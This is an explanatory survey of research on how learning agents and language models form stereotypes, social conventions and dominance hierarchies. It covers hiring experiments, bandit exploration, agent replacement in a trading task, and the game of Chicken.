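Unlike a real rating, the crown was always accurate. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues warn that an inaccurate signal, or one controlled by someone with bad intentions, could make matters worse. They also suggest adding such signals to systems already in use, which would avoid retraining them. Their experiment doesn't establish that this would work, because the agents had seen crowns throughout training. An agent that had never seen one would have no reason to treat it as a recommendation.

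Language-model agents have an easier task if their instructions include a written record of how others have behaved. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) describes a test in which such agents divided points between a stingy member of their own group and a generous outsider. Eleven of the fifteen OpenAI models tested favoured the outsider, while the four smallest favoured their own group. The record plays much the same role as the crown, since the model doesn't have to recognise anyone or work out what they did.

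A public reputation could also replace private memory, but it can have its own bias. Smit and Santos (2024), in *Fairness and Cooperation between Independent Reinforcement Learners through Indirect Reciprocity*, simulated a majority of 45 agents and a minority of 5. An agent could give up 1 point to give another agent 10, and could see whether that agent's reputation was good or bad and whether it belonged to the same group. Agents did not choose whom they met.

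The outcome depended on the rule for awarding reputations. Under a strict rule, an agent earned a good reputation by helping agents with good reputations and refusing to help those with bad ones. When this rule applied to everyone, the agents learned to cooperate and both groups benefited about equally. The researchers then kept this rule for dealings within a group, but judged dealings between groups by a simpler rule under which helping was always good and refusing was always bad. Agents could still learn to cooperate fairly, but often only the majority benefited.

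A majority also has more influence over whether anyone cooperates. In *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity* (2024), Smit and Santos show that if the majority refuses to help, the minority cannot keep up cooperation even among its own members, but a minority that refuses to help does not have this effect on the majority.

### Familiarity and contact

The boat race varies what agents learn about a colour, while *Tabula rasa agents display emergent in-group behavior* (Köster, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2025) varies how much contact they have with it. The researchers trained eight red and eight blue agents simultaneously. Agents collected coloured resources and then chose a partner to interact with, and both earned more if they had collected similar resources. The agents' own colours did not affect the reward.

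The agents trained partly with their own colour only and partly in mixed groups. To measure bias, the researchers regularly copied an agent, froze the copy and let it choose between a motionless red agent and a motionless blue one. Agents preferred their own colour, most strongly if they had never met the other group. If they had any contact with it, the preference declined as training went on. More contact reduced the bias, as did making the two colours look more alike.

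The bias remained very strong when a wall kept the groups apart but let them see each other. In another layout, most agents started in small cells where the only possible partner was of the other colour. The bias disappeared in this layout, provided that the two groups met during training.

Köster and colleagues also tested whether contact helped agents recognise individuals. They gave each agent a distinctive pixel and made one agent in each group a worse partner, because interacting with it froze both agents for longer. Agents never learned to avoid the worse partners when the extra delay was short, but learned to avoid them in both groups when it was long. At intermediate delays, they were better at picking out the worse partner in their own group, whose members they knew better.

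Runs with a larger gap in recognition also had a stronger overall group bias (correlations of 0.63 and 0.58 in two versions with 13 runs each). The researchers think agents blame an entire unfamiliar group for its one bad member. That is plausible, but the length of the delay also varied between runs and could have affected both measures.

These agents learned to recognise individuals, while the rowers apparently did not. One likely reason is that an agent could meet the same bad partner many times during training and gradually adjust its network to that partner's pixel, whereas the rowers had only eight races to learn a new set of badges.

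The conditions for contact were also unusually good, since both colours were equally rewarding to deal with and no agent could permanently exclude another. Even so, the bias took a long time to fade, and it affected even an unbiased agent. When the researchers gave one agent equal experience of both colours and then placed it among biased agents, it still interacted more with its own colour, because the biased agents were also choosing their partners.

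## Stereotypes that come from exploring too little

A false belief about a group can form even when all groups are equally good and nobody adapts to anyone. Someone tries one group first, does well, keeps choosing it, and never learns that the others are just as good. By contrast, agents in the boat race learned to judge by colour because colour predicted rowing in the communities where they trained, and miners in the trading task came to bring wood because the buyer expected it.

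### How one early failure can end the search

Computer scientists call this kind of choice a multi-armed bandit problem, after the "one-armed bandit", an old name for a slot machine. A gambler faces several machines, or arms, each with a fixed probability of paying out that the gambler doesn't know. In each round the gambler pulls one arm and sees only what that arm pays. Trying an unfamiliar arm (exploring) might reveal a better one, but it uses a round the gambler could have spent on the best arm found so far (exploiting).

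Suppose the arms are two groups of job applicants, and 90% of the applicants in each group would succeed. An employer who knows nothing about them estimates each group's success rate as

(1 + successes) / (2 + hires),

which is 50% for an untried group. The employer always hires from the group with the higher estimate.

| Round | Hire | Estimate for Group A | Estimate for Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
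| Start | | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | Group A, fails | 33% | 50% |
| 2 | Group B, succeeds | 33% | 67% |
| 3 | Group B, succeeds | 33% | 75% |
| 4 | Group B, fails | 33% | 60% |
| 5 | Group B, succeeds | 33% | 67% |

Both groups have now had one failure, but Group A's came first. The employer will go back to Group A only if the estimate for Group B falls below 33%. After the success in round 2, the chance of that ever happening is about 1 in 10,000.

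The mistake hurts only Group A, because the employer does just as well with applicants from Group B, who also succeed 90% of the time. Group A's members can't correct the estimate because the employer never sees their work. A group can also lose out without failing. If the first hire from Group A had succeeded, the employer would almost certainly have stayed with that group, leaving the estimate for Group B at 50%.

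A more careful employer could use Thompson sampling, a standard method that never quite stops exploring. It randomly draws a plausible success rate for each group and picks the group with the highest draw. The less the employer knows about a group, the more widely its draws vary. Even so, after one failure in Group A and nine straight successes in Group B, the employer would have only a 1 in 66 chance of choosing Group A. If the employer had never tried Group A, the chance would be 1 in 11.

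### Experiments in Toma City

In *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result From Locally Adaptive Exploration*, Bai, Fiske and Griffiths (2022) had simulated agents choose among four groups over 40 rounds. Everyone in every group had a 90% chance of giving a reward. The agents used Thompson sampling and began with no preference. Across 50 simulations, they still concentrated on one group and rated it above the others. Agents that met the groups at random judged them more accurately. Agents whose groups really differed, with reward rates from 10% to 90%, were also more accurate, but they still misjudged the groups they rarely chose.

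High success rates discourage exploration. If nearly everyone is helpful, the first group an agent tries usually looks good enough to stay with, whereas repeated failures would push the agent to try the other groups.

The researchers then turned the task into a game for people. Participants visited a fictional place called Toma City, home to four groups, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki, and in each of 40 rounds picked someone to help with a small business. Each success earned them one cent. The first experiment had 399 participants in eight conditions. In the main comparison, 55 people chose for themselves and 45 met each group ten times in random order.

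The choosers met their favourite group 22 times on average and their least favourite 5 times. All four groups had a true success rate of 90%, but the choosers estimated the rates at 86%, 67%, 57% and 42%, while those who met the groups at random estimated 93%, 88%, 83% and 76%.

A second experiment, with 2,005 participants, tested whether people have to make the choices themselves. Some watched a replay of another participant's choices and results, while others watched the same choices with the results in shuffled order. The spread in the table is the standard deviation of a participant's four estimates, in percentage points.

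| How participants met the groups | Average estimates, from top group to bottom | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| Chose for themselves | 84%, 72%, 62%, 52% | 12.9 |
| Watched someone else's choices and results | 89%, 75%, 65%, 54% | 14.3 |
| Watched the choices with shuffled results | 91%, 79%, 70%, 59% | 12.8 |
| Met the groups at random | 90%, 84%, 77%, 68% | 8.8 |

The watchers were slightly more biased than the choosers, which the researchers had not predicted. This rules out a sense of control as the explanation for the bias but is consistent with a lopsided sample. Shuffling the results reduced the spread only a little, so most of the effect seems to come from how often people saw each group.

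The effect was also much smaller than in the first experiment (d = 0.43 versus 1.14). People who chose which groups to meet reported a gap of 32 points between the top and bottom groups, but even people who met the groups at random reported a gap of 22, so uneven exploration seems to widen differences that people would partly imagine anyway.

Chance determines which group each person ends up favouring, so different people favour different groups. Bai and colleagues therefore present their result as an account of individual stereotypes. A society-wide stereotype requires something more, such as people passing on their impressions.

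### Avoidance that prevents correction

A bad impression of a group is harder to correct than a good one, because people who underrate a group avoid its members, while those who overrate it keep meeting them and eventually notice the mistake. Psychologists call this the hot-stove effect.

In the five experiments of *Avoidance Begets Avoidance*, Allidina and Cunningham (2021) found that a few bad encounters led participants to avoid a whole group. The avoidance lasted for two reasons. When participants could learn about someone only by approaching them, those who stayed away got no new information. Avoiding a group also made participants more likely to avoid it again, according to models fitted to their full histories.

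Some early evidence suggested that this habit can grow even when people's stated beliefs don't change. If so, telling people what they missed might correct their beliefs without changing their behaviour much.

People may learn even from getting no feedback. In a study described in On Wisconsin's *Social Science*, Cox, Xie and Devine asked more than 1,000 people to judge from social media profiles whether men were gay or straight. Participants stereotyped more over time when feedback mostly confirmed their stereotypes, and those who received no feedback showed a similar pattern.

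### Language models as employers

An employer who fills many kinds of job may generalize from one to another. After a bad experience with a doctor from one group, for example, the employer might avoid hiring a vet from that group. *Costly Exploration Produces Stereotypes With Dimensions of Warmth and Competence* (Bai, Griffiths and Fiske, 2025) made this possible in the Toma City game by having participants fill 20 kinds of job, which differed in how much warmth and competence people associate with them. Participants gave different groups different types of work, and some came to see one group as competent but cold and another as warm but incompetent.

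In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave language models the same task. In each of 40 rounds, the model saw a job opening and one applicant from each group, chose whom to hire, and learned whether the hire had succeeded. Every applicant had a 90% chance of success at every job. The record of earlier rounds stayed in the conversation, so the models could learn without any change to their networks.

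The researchers sorted the jobs into four types, represented by doctors, lawyers, childcare aides and janitors. For each group, let p₁ to p₄ be the shares of its hires that went to each type. The entropy of these shares,

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + p₃ log₂ p₃ + p₄ log₂ p₄),

is 2 if the group's hires are spread evenly and 0 if they are all in one type. The stratification index is 2 minus the average entropy, so it runs from 0 (no sorting) to 2 (complete sorting). The last column below translates each score into a rough equivalent, assuming that each group has one main job type and spreads its other hires evenly.

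| Who made the hires | Stratification index | Share of a group's hires in its main job type |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | 0.25 | 53% |
| People | 0.84 | 76% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, reasoning step by step | 0.89 | 78% |
| Average of the leading models tested | 1.39 | 90% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.41 | 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, answering directly | 1.79 | 97% |
| OpenAI o3 | 1.83 | 98% |

Random assignment scores above zero because, with only about ten hires per group, chance alone produces some imbalance. All the leading models scored higher than people, though the difference between Qwen and people was within the margin of error.

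The researchers also tested older or smaller models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama and Qwen families. Newer and larger models sorted significantly more than older and smaller ones. Claude Sonnet 4 scored more than eight times as high as Claude 3 Haiku when both answered directly. Models that did better on BBQ, a benchmark that uses single questions to test for familiar social biases, tended to do worse here. None of the models is newer than mid-2025, so the trend may not hold for later ones.

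Wu and colleagues suggest that stronger models draw more precise conclusions from past results. Yet when the groups did differ, with each best at a different type of job, two of the models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, named the best group 26% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Doubling the number of rounds didn't help. But the test was very hard, because success rates ranged only from 75% to 90% and 40 rounds allow an average of 2.5 hires for each pairing of group and job type.

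### Where the models' biases came from

A model might associate an invented name with a type of work before the game begins. To test this, the researchers compared runs. The same model usually gave a group different work each time, and its choices varied about as much as people's did. This suggests most of the sorting came from chance results early in a run. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) found that interacting models can also develop a collective bias that none of them shows alone.

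Claude Sonnet 4 is a partial exception. When it answered directly, its assignments varied only about half as much between runs as those of most other models. In a separate test, the researchers collected 400 first choices from each model, before it had seen any results. Claude's choices had a stratification index of 0.23. The researchers compare this with 0.25 for random assignment, but the 0.25 comes from runs of 40 hires. With 400 hires spread evenly over the groups, random assignment would score only about 0.02, so some of Claude's sorting may have been there from the start.

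### What reduced the sorting

The researchers tried to make the models explore more, or rely less on group membership.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | Slightly less sorting in most models, often too little to rule out chance |
| More randomness in the model's output | No clear change in three models; Qwen fell only to 0.91 |
| New settings without points: placing refugees in cities or conscripts in camps | Average scores of 1.13 and 1.26 |
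| Success rate of 10% instead of 90% | GPT-4o came close to random assignment |
| A different, more realistic success rate for each job | GPT-4o scored 0.60 to 0.82 |
| Adding refugees' age and education | Average score fell by 0.70 |
| Adding refugees' hair colour and tattoo shape | Average score fell by 0.42 |
| Asking for fairness, or appealing to the model's or the city's values | Sometimes helped, but much less than a bonus |
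| A bonus for variety | Nearly all models scored below random assignment; Gemini stayed biased |

The bonus was the most reliable remedy. For each hire, the model earned an extra

1 / (1 + n)

points, where n is the number of earlier hires from the same group for the same type of job. The first such hire therefore adds 1 point, the second 1/2 and the third 1/3. This is enough to outweigh a false belief almost immediately. An untried group that seems to have only a 50% chance of success is worth 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 points. A group that has filled one such job already is worth no more than that, even if the model is certain it will succeed again.

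However, a score below random assignment means that the models spread their hires more evenly than chance would. They were following an incentive to do so, and the score doesn't show whether they had stopped believing that the groups differed. The bonus also led to fewer successful hires when the researchers made each group best at a different type of job. This loss should shrink in a longer game, because once a group has filled ten jobs of one type, the next adds only 0.09 points.

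People's choices also changed more readily than their beliefs. In a further experiment with 807 participants, Bai and colleagues tested a bonus for variety, a lower success rate, and a travel restriction that made two of the four groups unavailable in most rounds. All three made hiring clearly more varied. They also brought participants' ratings of the groups' warmth and competence closer together, but less strongly. In three studies by Bischofberger, Saulin and colleagues, reported in *Learning from financial rewards and punishments reduces the in-group bias*, learning from payments and penalties made people less biased in whom they approached, but no less biased in their impressions.

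### Which remedy fits which cause

An employer who avoids a group may have explored too little, or the group may really do worse. Assigning applicants at random for a while would help distinguish these cases. If the neglected group does as well as the others, the employer hadn't tried it enough.

If a group does worse, the employer's expectations might still be the cause. Tang and colleagues showed this for the miners in the trading task through a comparison with a random buyer. In the boat race, expectations could not change how the bots rowed, so a learned correlation is the remaining explanation.

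Comparing several decision-makers also helps show whether a stereotype comes from too little exploration. Decision-makers that explore too little each end up with their own favourite, whereas those that have all learned the same correlation tend to share one. When Wu and colleagues used White, Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants and stereotypically associated jobs, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash still sorted applicants heavily by group, but their assignments were much more alike from run to run, which suggests that they drew on associations from their training data. Behavioural confirmation can produce either pattern, depending on whether the groups differ to begin with.

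More exploration corrects a belief only if the evidence contradicts it. For the employer at the start of this section, ten more hires from Group A, nine of them successful, would raise the estimate from 33% to 77%. In the boat race's biased communities, trying more partners would only have confirmed that colour predicted rowing. A lasting crown that marked good rowers worked better there. Exploration would still help an agent that could still learn after moving to a fairer community, because it might otherwise keep avoiding a colour that no longer predicted rowing.

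The buyer in the trading task gets plenty of evidence, since it deals with every seller and even a wrong guess shows which of the two resources the seller brought. Once the miners in the wood group have switched to wood, more evidence only confirms that they bring it. A bonus for guessing against the label could still help, by making the buyer guess stone often enough for miners to earn more from selling stone than from selling wood.

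## What remains after every agent has been replaced

In the trading task, agents formed a stereotype of the wood group because most of its members really were choppers. In their third study, Gelpí and colleagues tested whether the stereotype would survive once that majority was gone, along with all the agents who had helped form the stereotype.

### Five rounds of replacement

The researchers kept training the 300 sellers and the market decider from the second study, but gradually replaced the sellers with untrained ones, a fifth at a time. Half of the newcomers were choppers and half were miners, whatever their label. After five rounds, no original seller was left. The researchers then replaced the market decider with an untrained one too.

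Two-thirds of the original choppers and miners in the wood group were choppers, so their skill fitted the label. Once newcomers make up a share f of the group, the proportion whose skill fits is

(1 − f) × 2/3 + f × 1/2,

which falls by about 3.3 percentage points per round.

| Rounds completed | Newcomers | Skill fits the label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 67% |
| 1 | 20% | 63% |
| 2 | 40% | 60% |
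| 3 | 60% | 57% |
| 4 | 80% | 53% |
| 5 | 100% | 50% |

The formula assumes that builders stay as common as before. If all the newcomers were choppers or miners, as the paper's wording suggests, the share would fall slightly faster at first, to 62.5% after one round, but would still end at 50%. At that point majority and minority agents are equally common, and "majority" and "minority" indicate only whether an agent's skill happens to fit the old stereotype.

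The stereotype grew stronger as its basis disappeared. Majority agents already collected and sold the resource they were good at more often than minority agents did, and this gap widened by at least 21 percentage points between the first replacement and the last (d ≥ 1.99). The decider's guesses became 8.4 points more stereotyped (d = 1.08).

By the end, minority agents mostly collected the resource they were bad at, though they still tried to sell both resources about equally often. Equal attempts can still lead to unequal sales. If the decider guesses stone 15% of the time and wood the rest of the time, a miner that offers both equally often, and always has enough of each, completes nearly six times as many sales of wood.

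Gelpí and colleagues also tested the decider on identity codes it had never seen. In the first study it had guessed at random, but here it guessed according to the label more often than the sellers' skills justified. This rate stayed steady while the skills evened out.

Average reward was 1.39 points lower than in the second study (d = 3.65), a drop about ten times as large as the one between the first and second studies. Part of the drop occurred because the convention lowers minority agents' reward more than it raises majority agents' reward, and replacement made minority agents more common. If each kind of agent had earned the same as in the second study, and builders had stayed as common as before, the average would have fallen by about 0.4. Deeper conformity among the minority agents probably accounts for much of the rest. But if the newcomers included no builders, some of the loss is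 unrelated to stereotypes, because a builder that collects its own materials earns about 0.7 points per step from houses, compared with 0.27 for a seller whose goods the decider expects.

It is similarly unclear how much of the rise in conformity came from replacing agents. Minority agents were still moving away from their skills when the second study ended, so behaviour might have become more stereotyped with further training even if no agents had been replaced. A run of the same length without replacement would show how much replacement added. That comparison isn't needed to show that the stereotype survived, because the newcomers started with no habits.

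### How newcomers pick up the stereotype

The convention reaches a new seller only through its sales, and these teach it something different from what they taught the first generation.

If an untrained miner in the wood group takes each of the seven possible actions equally often, in 100 turns it collects about 10.7 units of stone and 3.6 of wood, enough for 5.4 sales of stone and 1.8 of wood. It also tries to sell each material about 14 times. The table leaves out buying and building.

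| Chance that the decider guesses stone | Sales of stone | Sales of wood |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, as with an untrained decider | 5.4 | 1.8 |
| 5%, as with a strongly stereotyping decider | 0.7 | 1.8 |

An original miner therefore earned most of its first rewards from stone, while a miner that joins later earns most of its first rewards from wood, even though it collects only a third as much wood. The later miner may never form a habit of selling stone, so it may have none to give up.

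Replacement probably also removed exceptions to the stereotype. The decider had time to learn about some of the original miners individually before so many others conformed, and those miners could keep selling stone. When one of them left, its replacement had an unfamiliar code, so the decider could judge it only by its label.

### A new decider among trained sellers

During the five rounds, the trained decider and the remaining trained sellers both supported the convention. When the researchers replaced the decider, only the sellers' habits were left to support it. Although the new decider had no expectations about anyone and the label no longer indicated skill, it developed the same stereotypes as the old one.

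The sellers' behaviour gave the new decider good reason to rely on the group label. If majority agents nearly always offer wood, minority agents offer it half the time, and the two come to market equally often, then 75% of the wood group's offers are wood. The original decider would have seen only 67% if all its sellers had followed their skills. The label now predicted what sellers brought better than before, even though it no longer indicated what they were good at.

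The sellers' habits also had to last until the new decider had learned the label. An untrained decider guesses stone about half the time, so the conforming miners would briefly have done better by going back to stone. But the decider receives dozens of offers every turn from 300 sellers, and each seller learns the result of at most one, so the decider can detect a pattern across the group before most sellers have enough evidence to change.

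### What the overlap leaves open

At every stage of the experiment, newcomers joined agents that were already trained. The results show that a stereotype can outlast everyone who formed it if old and new agents overlap. They don't show how much overlap it needs, or whether the decider or the sellers matter more. Replacing agents all at once would help answer both questions.

| Replaced at once | Still trained | What survival of the stereotype would show |
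|---|---|---|
| All the sellers | The decider | The decider's expectations are enough |
| The decider | All the sellers | The sellers' habits are enough |
| Everyone | Nobody | Something other than learned behaviour carries it |

Gelpí and colleagues ran only the second of these tests, at the end of the experiment. The stereotype should vanish in the third, because the agents would be as untrained as those at the start of the first study and the label would again be unrelated to skill.

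The outcome of replacing all the sellers is harder to predict. Suppose trained sellers in the wood group offer wood 85% of the time and untrained ones half the time. If a share f of the sellers is untrained, a decider that always guesses wood earns an average of

(1 − f) × 0.7

points per offer, leaving out sellers with too little to sell. That is 0.56 when a fifth of the sellers are new, so the decider has no reason to change its guesses. When all of them are new it is zero, and what happens next depends on whether the miners learn to bring wood before the decider stops expecting it.

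Faster turnover would have a similar effect. If the researchers replaced another fifth of the sellers before the previous newcomers had learned much, up to four-fifths might be nearly untrained at once, and always guessing wood would earn just 0.14. The convention should then be weaker, and might not survive a period in which chance favoured stone.

A decider that explored more would give miners a chance to sell stone. Miners do better with stone once the decider guesses stone more than 15% of the time. A decider that otherwise always guessed wood would have to guess at random in about 30% of cases to reach that rate. While everyone was still bringing wood, this would lower its average reward from 1 point per sale to 0.7, so it would need some incentive to keep exploring.

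The paper's supplement reports results for other ratios of majority to minority agents, other hyperparameters (settings fixed before training) and other learning algorithms. These results bear on how general the stereotype is and how strong it might be when replacement begins. The paper doesn't describe any of them as changing the order or speed of replacement, and Gelpí's project page, *Modelling emergent social phenomena*, lists no later study that does.

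### Traditions that fade

Psychologists had replaced the members of human groups in this way decades earlier. In 1961, Robert Jacobs and Donald Campbell used an illusion in which a stationary light in a dark room seems to move. Most members of the first groups were stooges who publicly reported exaggerated movement, and the real participants went along with them. The experimenters then replaced the stooges one by one with new participants, and later replaced those participants too. The exaggeration persisted for several replacements after the last stooge left, but the reports gradually returned to normal.

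A simple calculation shows how a tradition can do both. Suppose people would report 5 inches of movement on their own, the stooges report 15, and each new generation reports a value three-quarters of the way from its own impression to the previous generation's report.

| Generation after the stooges | Report in inches |
|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5 |
| 2 | 10.6 |
| 3 | 9.2 |
| 4 | 8.2 |
| 5 | 7.4 |

Each generation removes a quarter of the remaining exaggeration. The tradition fades because every newcomer forms its own impression of the light, which the group's reports do not alter. In the trading task, by contrast, a newcomer learns from its own experience that wood sells. That experience supports the tradition, so nothing pulls the group back towards its members' skills.

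Mesoudi and Whiten (2008), in *The multiple roles of cultural transmission experiments in understanding human cultural evolution*, distinguish this replacement method from the transmission chain, in which each person passes material to the next. Chains tend to shift material towards what people already believe. When the psychologist Frederic Bartlett had English participants retell folk tales from other societies, they dropped supernatural events that made no sense to them or replaced them with familiar ones. In later experiments, the material drifted towards existing gender stereotypes. Turnover can therefore strengthen a stereotype even if nobody's behaviour confirms it, provided that newcomers already hold the stereotype, which untrained networks do not.

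A rule can also keep its force while its wording changes. In an experiment from *Norms emerge through iterated learning*, the first people in each chain read that "Glerks are not allowed to eat purple berries". The share of responses that simply restated the rule fell from 91% in the first generation to 63% in the fourth, but participants in the fourth generation still judged that eating the berries was forbidden and would lead to trouble.

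### Renewal that spreads one language

Turnover can also help a population agree. Lipowska and Lipowski (2018), in *Emergence of linguistic conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, simulated agents that have to settle on a word for an object. Their agents have no neural networks. Each keeps a weight for every word, starting at 1, and a speaker chooses word i with probability

wᵢ^α / (w₁^α + w₂^α + …).

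The speaker and the hearer then both add 1 to the weight of the chosen word. In most simulations α was 2, which exaggerates small leads. An agent with weights of 3 and 1 uses the first word 90% of the time, compared with 75% if α were 1.

When any agent could talk to any other, nearly all soon used the same word. But when 10,000 agents were placed on a square grid and spoke only to their neighbours, the population split into patches that used different words. The pattern hardly changed between the point when agents had spoken an average of 1,000 times each and the point when they had spoken 10,000 times. On random networks, agents agreed on a word when they had ten neighbours on average, but not when they had two or three.

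The patches lasted because experienced agents had become almost unable to change. An agent with weights of 1,000 and 1 for two words would have to use or hear the second word 999 more times before it was equally likely to say either. A newcomer has weights of 1 and 1, so after hearing a word once, it chooses that word 80% of the time.

Lipowska and Lipowski then added renewal, giving each chosen speaker a small chance of being replaced by a new agent. With α above 1, this kept the population from getting stuck and made efficient communication much more likely. A newcomer in the middle of a patch learns the same word as its predecessor, because all its neighbours use it. But where one patch bulges into another, most of a newcomer's neighbours may use the other word, so the bulge shrinks as agents are replaced. *Homonyms and context in signalling game with reinforcement learning* uses renewal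 for the same reason, to keep accumulated weights from stopping communication.

Wiping agents' memories also helped them agree in Shoham and Tennenholtz's driving model, and replacing an agent erases its memory too. In all these cases, turnover weakens the habits that have the least support among surrounding agents. This is usually good for a language, since a speaker loses little by learning the common word. In the trading task, the least supported habits belonged to miners who still sold stone, and their replacements earned less as a result.

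### Generations that improve

Each generation can also do better than the last, as Cook, Lu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Artificial Generational Intelligence*. Their agents had to discover a hidden sequence of digits, find the right order to visit goals on a grid, or plan a short route through cities whose positions they couldn't fully see.

In one version, every generation starts with random networks, and each newcomer trains in its own copy of the world alongside fixed members of the previous generation. It gets no reward for imitating them. In the other version, the networks stay the same and a generation consists of what an agent has stored in its internal state during an episode. The older agent becomes harder to see as the episode goes on. If there are K trials, numbered from 0, the chance of seeing it at any step of trial k is

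1 − k/(K − 1).

With five trials, this chance falls from 100% to 75%, 50%, 25% and 0%, so the newcomer must manage alone in the last trial.

In both versions, performance improved over generations, and the final agents did better than agents that had the same total experience in a single lifetime. Newcomers benefited from what their predecessors had found but also explored enough to improve on it. In the version that relies on internal states, the researchers helped by choosing the best member of each generation as the model for the next.

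In these tasks, the correct answer does not depend on what the other agents do. An agent that predicts the correct digit gains a point even if its predecessor always got that digit wrong, so newcomers can find and correct inherited mistakes. A miner who goes against the stereotype by offering stone, however, gains nothing unless the decider also changes its guess.

### When newcomers would abandon the convention

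How newcomers treat a convention thus depends largely on what they learn from their own rewards while the earlier agents' influence lasts. Turnover preserves a convention if agents earn more reward by following it than by deviating, even if everyone would be better off with a different one. Turnover weakens a tradition if newcomers can check it against something the group doesn't control, and improves a practice if they can also learn from their predecessors and recognise a better result when they find one.

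Whether the same convention survives replacement can depend on prices. If the decider guesses stone only 5% of the time, a miner takes about 2.5 times as long to sell stone as to sell wood. If stone also sold for more than 2.5 times the price of wood, newcomers with a talent for mining would do better to offer stone despite the failed sales. They would give the decider more and more evidence against the stereotype, so replacement should erode it.

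An inefficient convention can also survive turnover when no single newcomer can gain by leaving it. In Allelopathic Harvest, for example, agents kept an all-yellow map although they all preferred red. Replacing them a few at a time would not remove the slow mixed-color stage between yellow and red.

### Newcomers trained to fit in

Designers may not want a newcomer to learn a convention by trial and error, especially in traffic. Agents that practise only with copies of themselves can settle on a convention that works among them but fails with other agents. In a simulation from *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2019), groups of ten agents learned to drive through a grid to their goals. Some groups learned to keep to one side of the road and some to the other, and agents earned less reward when they joined a group with the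 opposite habit.

The researchers' remedy was to show the newcomer a few examples of what members of the existing group had done. During practice, it then maximised

expected reward + λ × Σ log π(a | s),

where the sum runs over the examples and π(a | s) is the probability that the newcomer's policy gives to the observed action a in situation s. An example adds −0.7 if the newcomer would act the same way half the time, but −4.6 if it would do so only once in a hundred times. The penalty steers practice towards the group's convention, and practice fills in everything the examples leave out.

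Adding examples of the group's behavior to practice worked much better than practice alone. Imitation alone also failed, because there were too few examples to cover the situations a driver meets. In a version of the Stag Hunt, the combined method led agents to a risky convention that they very rarely found by themselves. Lerer and Peysakhovich proved that starting from such examples never makes an agent less likely to reach the group's convention. Their proof covers only a simplified learning rule and games in which conformity by some agents makes conformity more attractive to others.

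The method assumes that new agents should learn the existing convention. If a designer used the method to prepare a miner for the wood group and drew the examples from sellers who brought wood, the miner would already follow that convention when it joined.

Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026), in *ConventionPlay*, trained newcomers to test whether a partner could follow a better convention. They compare the newcomer to a chef joining a kitchen, who can adopt the existing division of tasks or suggest a better one. In training, some partners know a single convention and others can follow several but not all of them. The newcomer can't tell at first which kind it has met, so it learns to try a more valuable convention briefly and to give way if the partner doesn't follow.

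In a matching game of 20 rounds, the newcomer took three to six rounds to adopt the convention of a partner that would never change, while most agents trained by other methods did so within one to three. When some conventions were worth more than others, holding out lowered the newcomer's reward by up to 5% with inflexible partners and raised it by 10% to 50% with adaptable ones.

These newcomers meet one partner at a time, and both partners receive the same reward, so a convention that is better for one is better for both. A miner in the trading task has much less influence, because it shares its label with 99 other sellers and the decider has no reason to prefer stone. The miner would have to keep offering stone until the decider learned its individual code, and most of its sales would fail in the meantime.

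## How a dominance order is passed to newcomers

A newcomer to the trading task takes on a reputation that it shares with 99 other sellers, but other conventions concern particular individuals. In a small flock of hens, one hen regularly gives way to another, and both remember which one yields. The zoologist Thorleif Schjelderup-Ebbe described these pecking orders in 1922, and biologists now call them dominance hierarchies. In *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2024) found that learning agents form them too, and tested whether a few members of an established order could pass it on to untrained agents.

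### The game of Chicken

The agents play Chicken, the game behind Schelling's example of two drivers speeding towards each other. Each player chooses "hawk" (keep going) or "dove" (swerve). Rachum and colleagues used these payoffs:

| | Ben plays dove | Ben plays hawk |
|---|---|---|
| Anna plays dove | Anna 0, Ben 0 | Anna −2, Ben 5 |
| Anna plays hawk | Anna 5, Ben −2 | Anna −10, Ben −10 |

If one plays hawk and the other plays dove, neither can gain by changing alone. The game therefore has two stable equilibria, one favouring Anna and the other favouring Ben.

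Like Bach or Stravinsky, this game also has an equilibrium in which both players choose at random. Against an opponent who plays hawk with probability h, playing dove earns an average of −2h, and playing hawk earns 5(1 − h) − 10h, or 5 − 15h. These are equal when h is 5/13, so each player plays hawk about 38% of the time. They crash in about 15% of rounds, and each earns an average of −10/13, or about −0.77.

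If Anna always plays hawk and Ben always plays dove, she earns 5 and he earns −2. Their average rises to 1.5, but Ben is worse off than he was without a convention. In the concert game, even the player who gave in did better with a convention than without one.

Ben still yields because, as long as Anna always plays hawk, he loses 2 points by yielding and 10 by fighting. He might eventually change her behaviour, since she would do better to yield if he played hawk more than 5/13 of the time. But until she changed, he would take the larger loss every time he fought, and an independent learner doesn't accept losses now to change what another agent learns. Rachum and colleagues suggest trying algorithms that do take other agents' learning into account, known as opponent shaping.

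Ben would also be better off if Anna alone switched to dove, because he would then earn 0 instead of −2. Their arrangement therefore fails Lewis's stricter test for a convention, which requires that nobody would have been better off if any one person had acted differently. It is still a convention in the looser sense used for learning agents.

### How one agent comes to dominate another

A small difference early in training can decide which agent yields. Playing hawk earns an agent 5 − 13h points more per round than playing dove, where h is the probability that its opponent plays hawk. Suppose Anna starts by playing hawk 50% of the time and Ben 48%. Hawk then earns Anna 1.24 points less than dove, and it earns Ben 1.5 points less. Both learn to play hawk less often, but Ben changes faster because his loss is larger. Once he plays hawk less than 38% of the time, hawk becomes the better choice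 for Anna. She then plays it more often, which gives Ben more reason to yield.

*Deep Learning Agents Trained For Avoidance Behave Like Hawks And Doves* (Reddi and Vinnicombe, 2025) reports a similar result in a task where two agents had to cross a grid without colliding, either from opposite sides or at right angles. One agent learned to go straight to its goal while the other stepped aside or waited, though the researchers had expected them to share the work of avoiding each other. The agent that went straight was the one that had found the reward first.

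### Six agents and 248 orders

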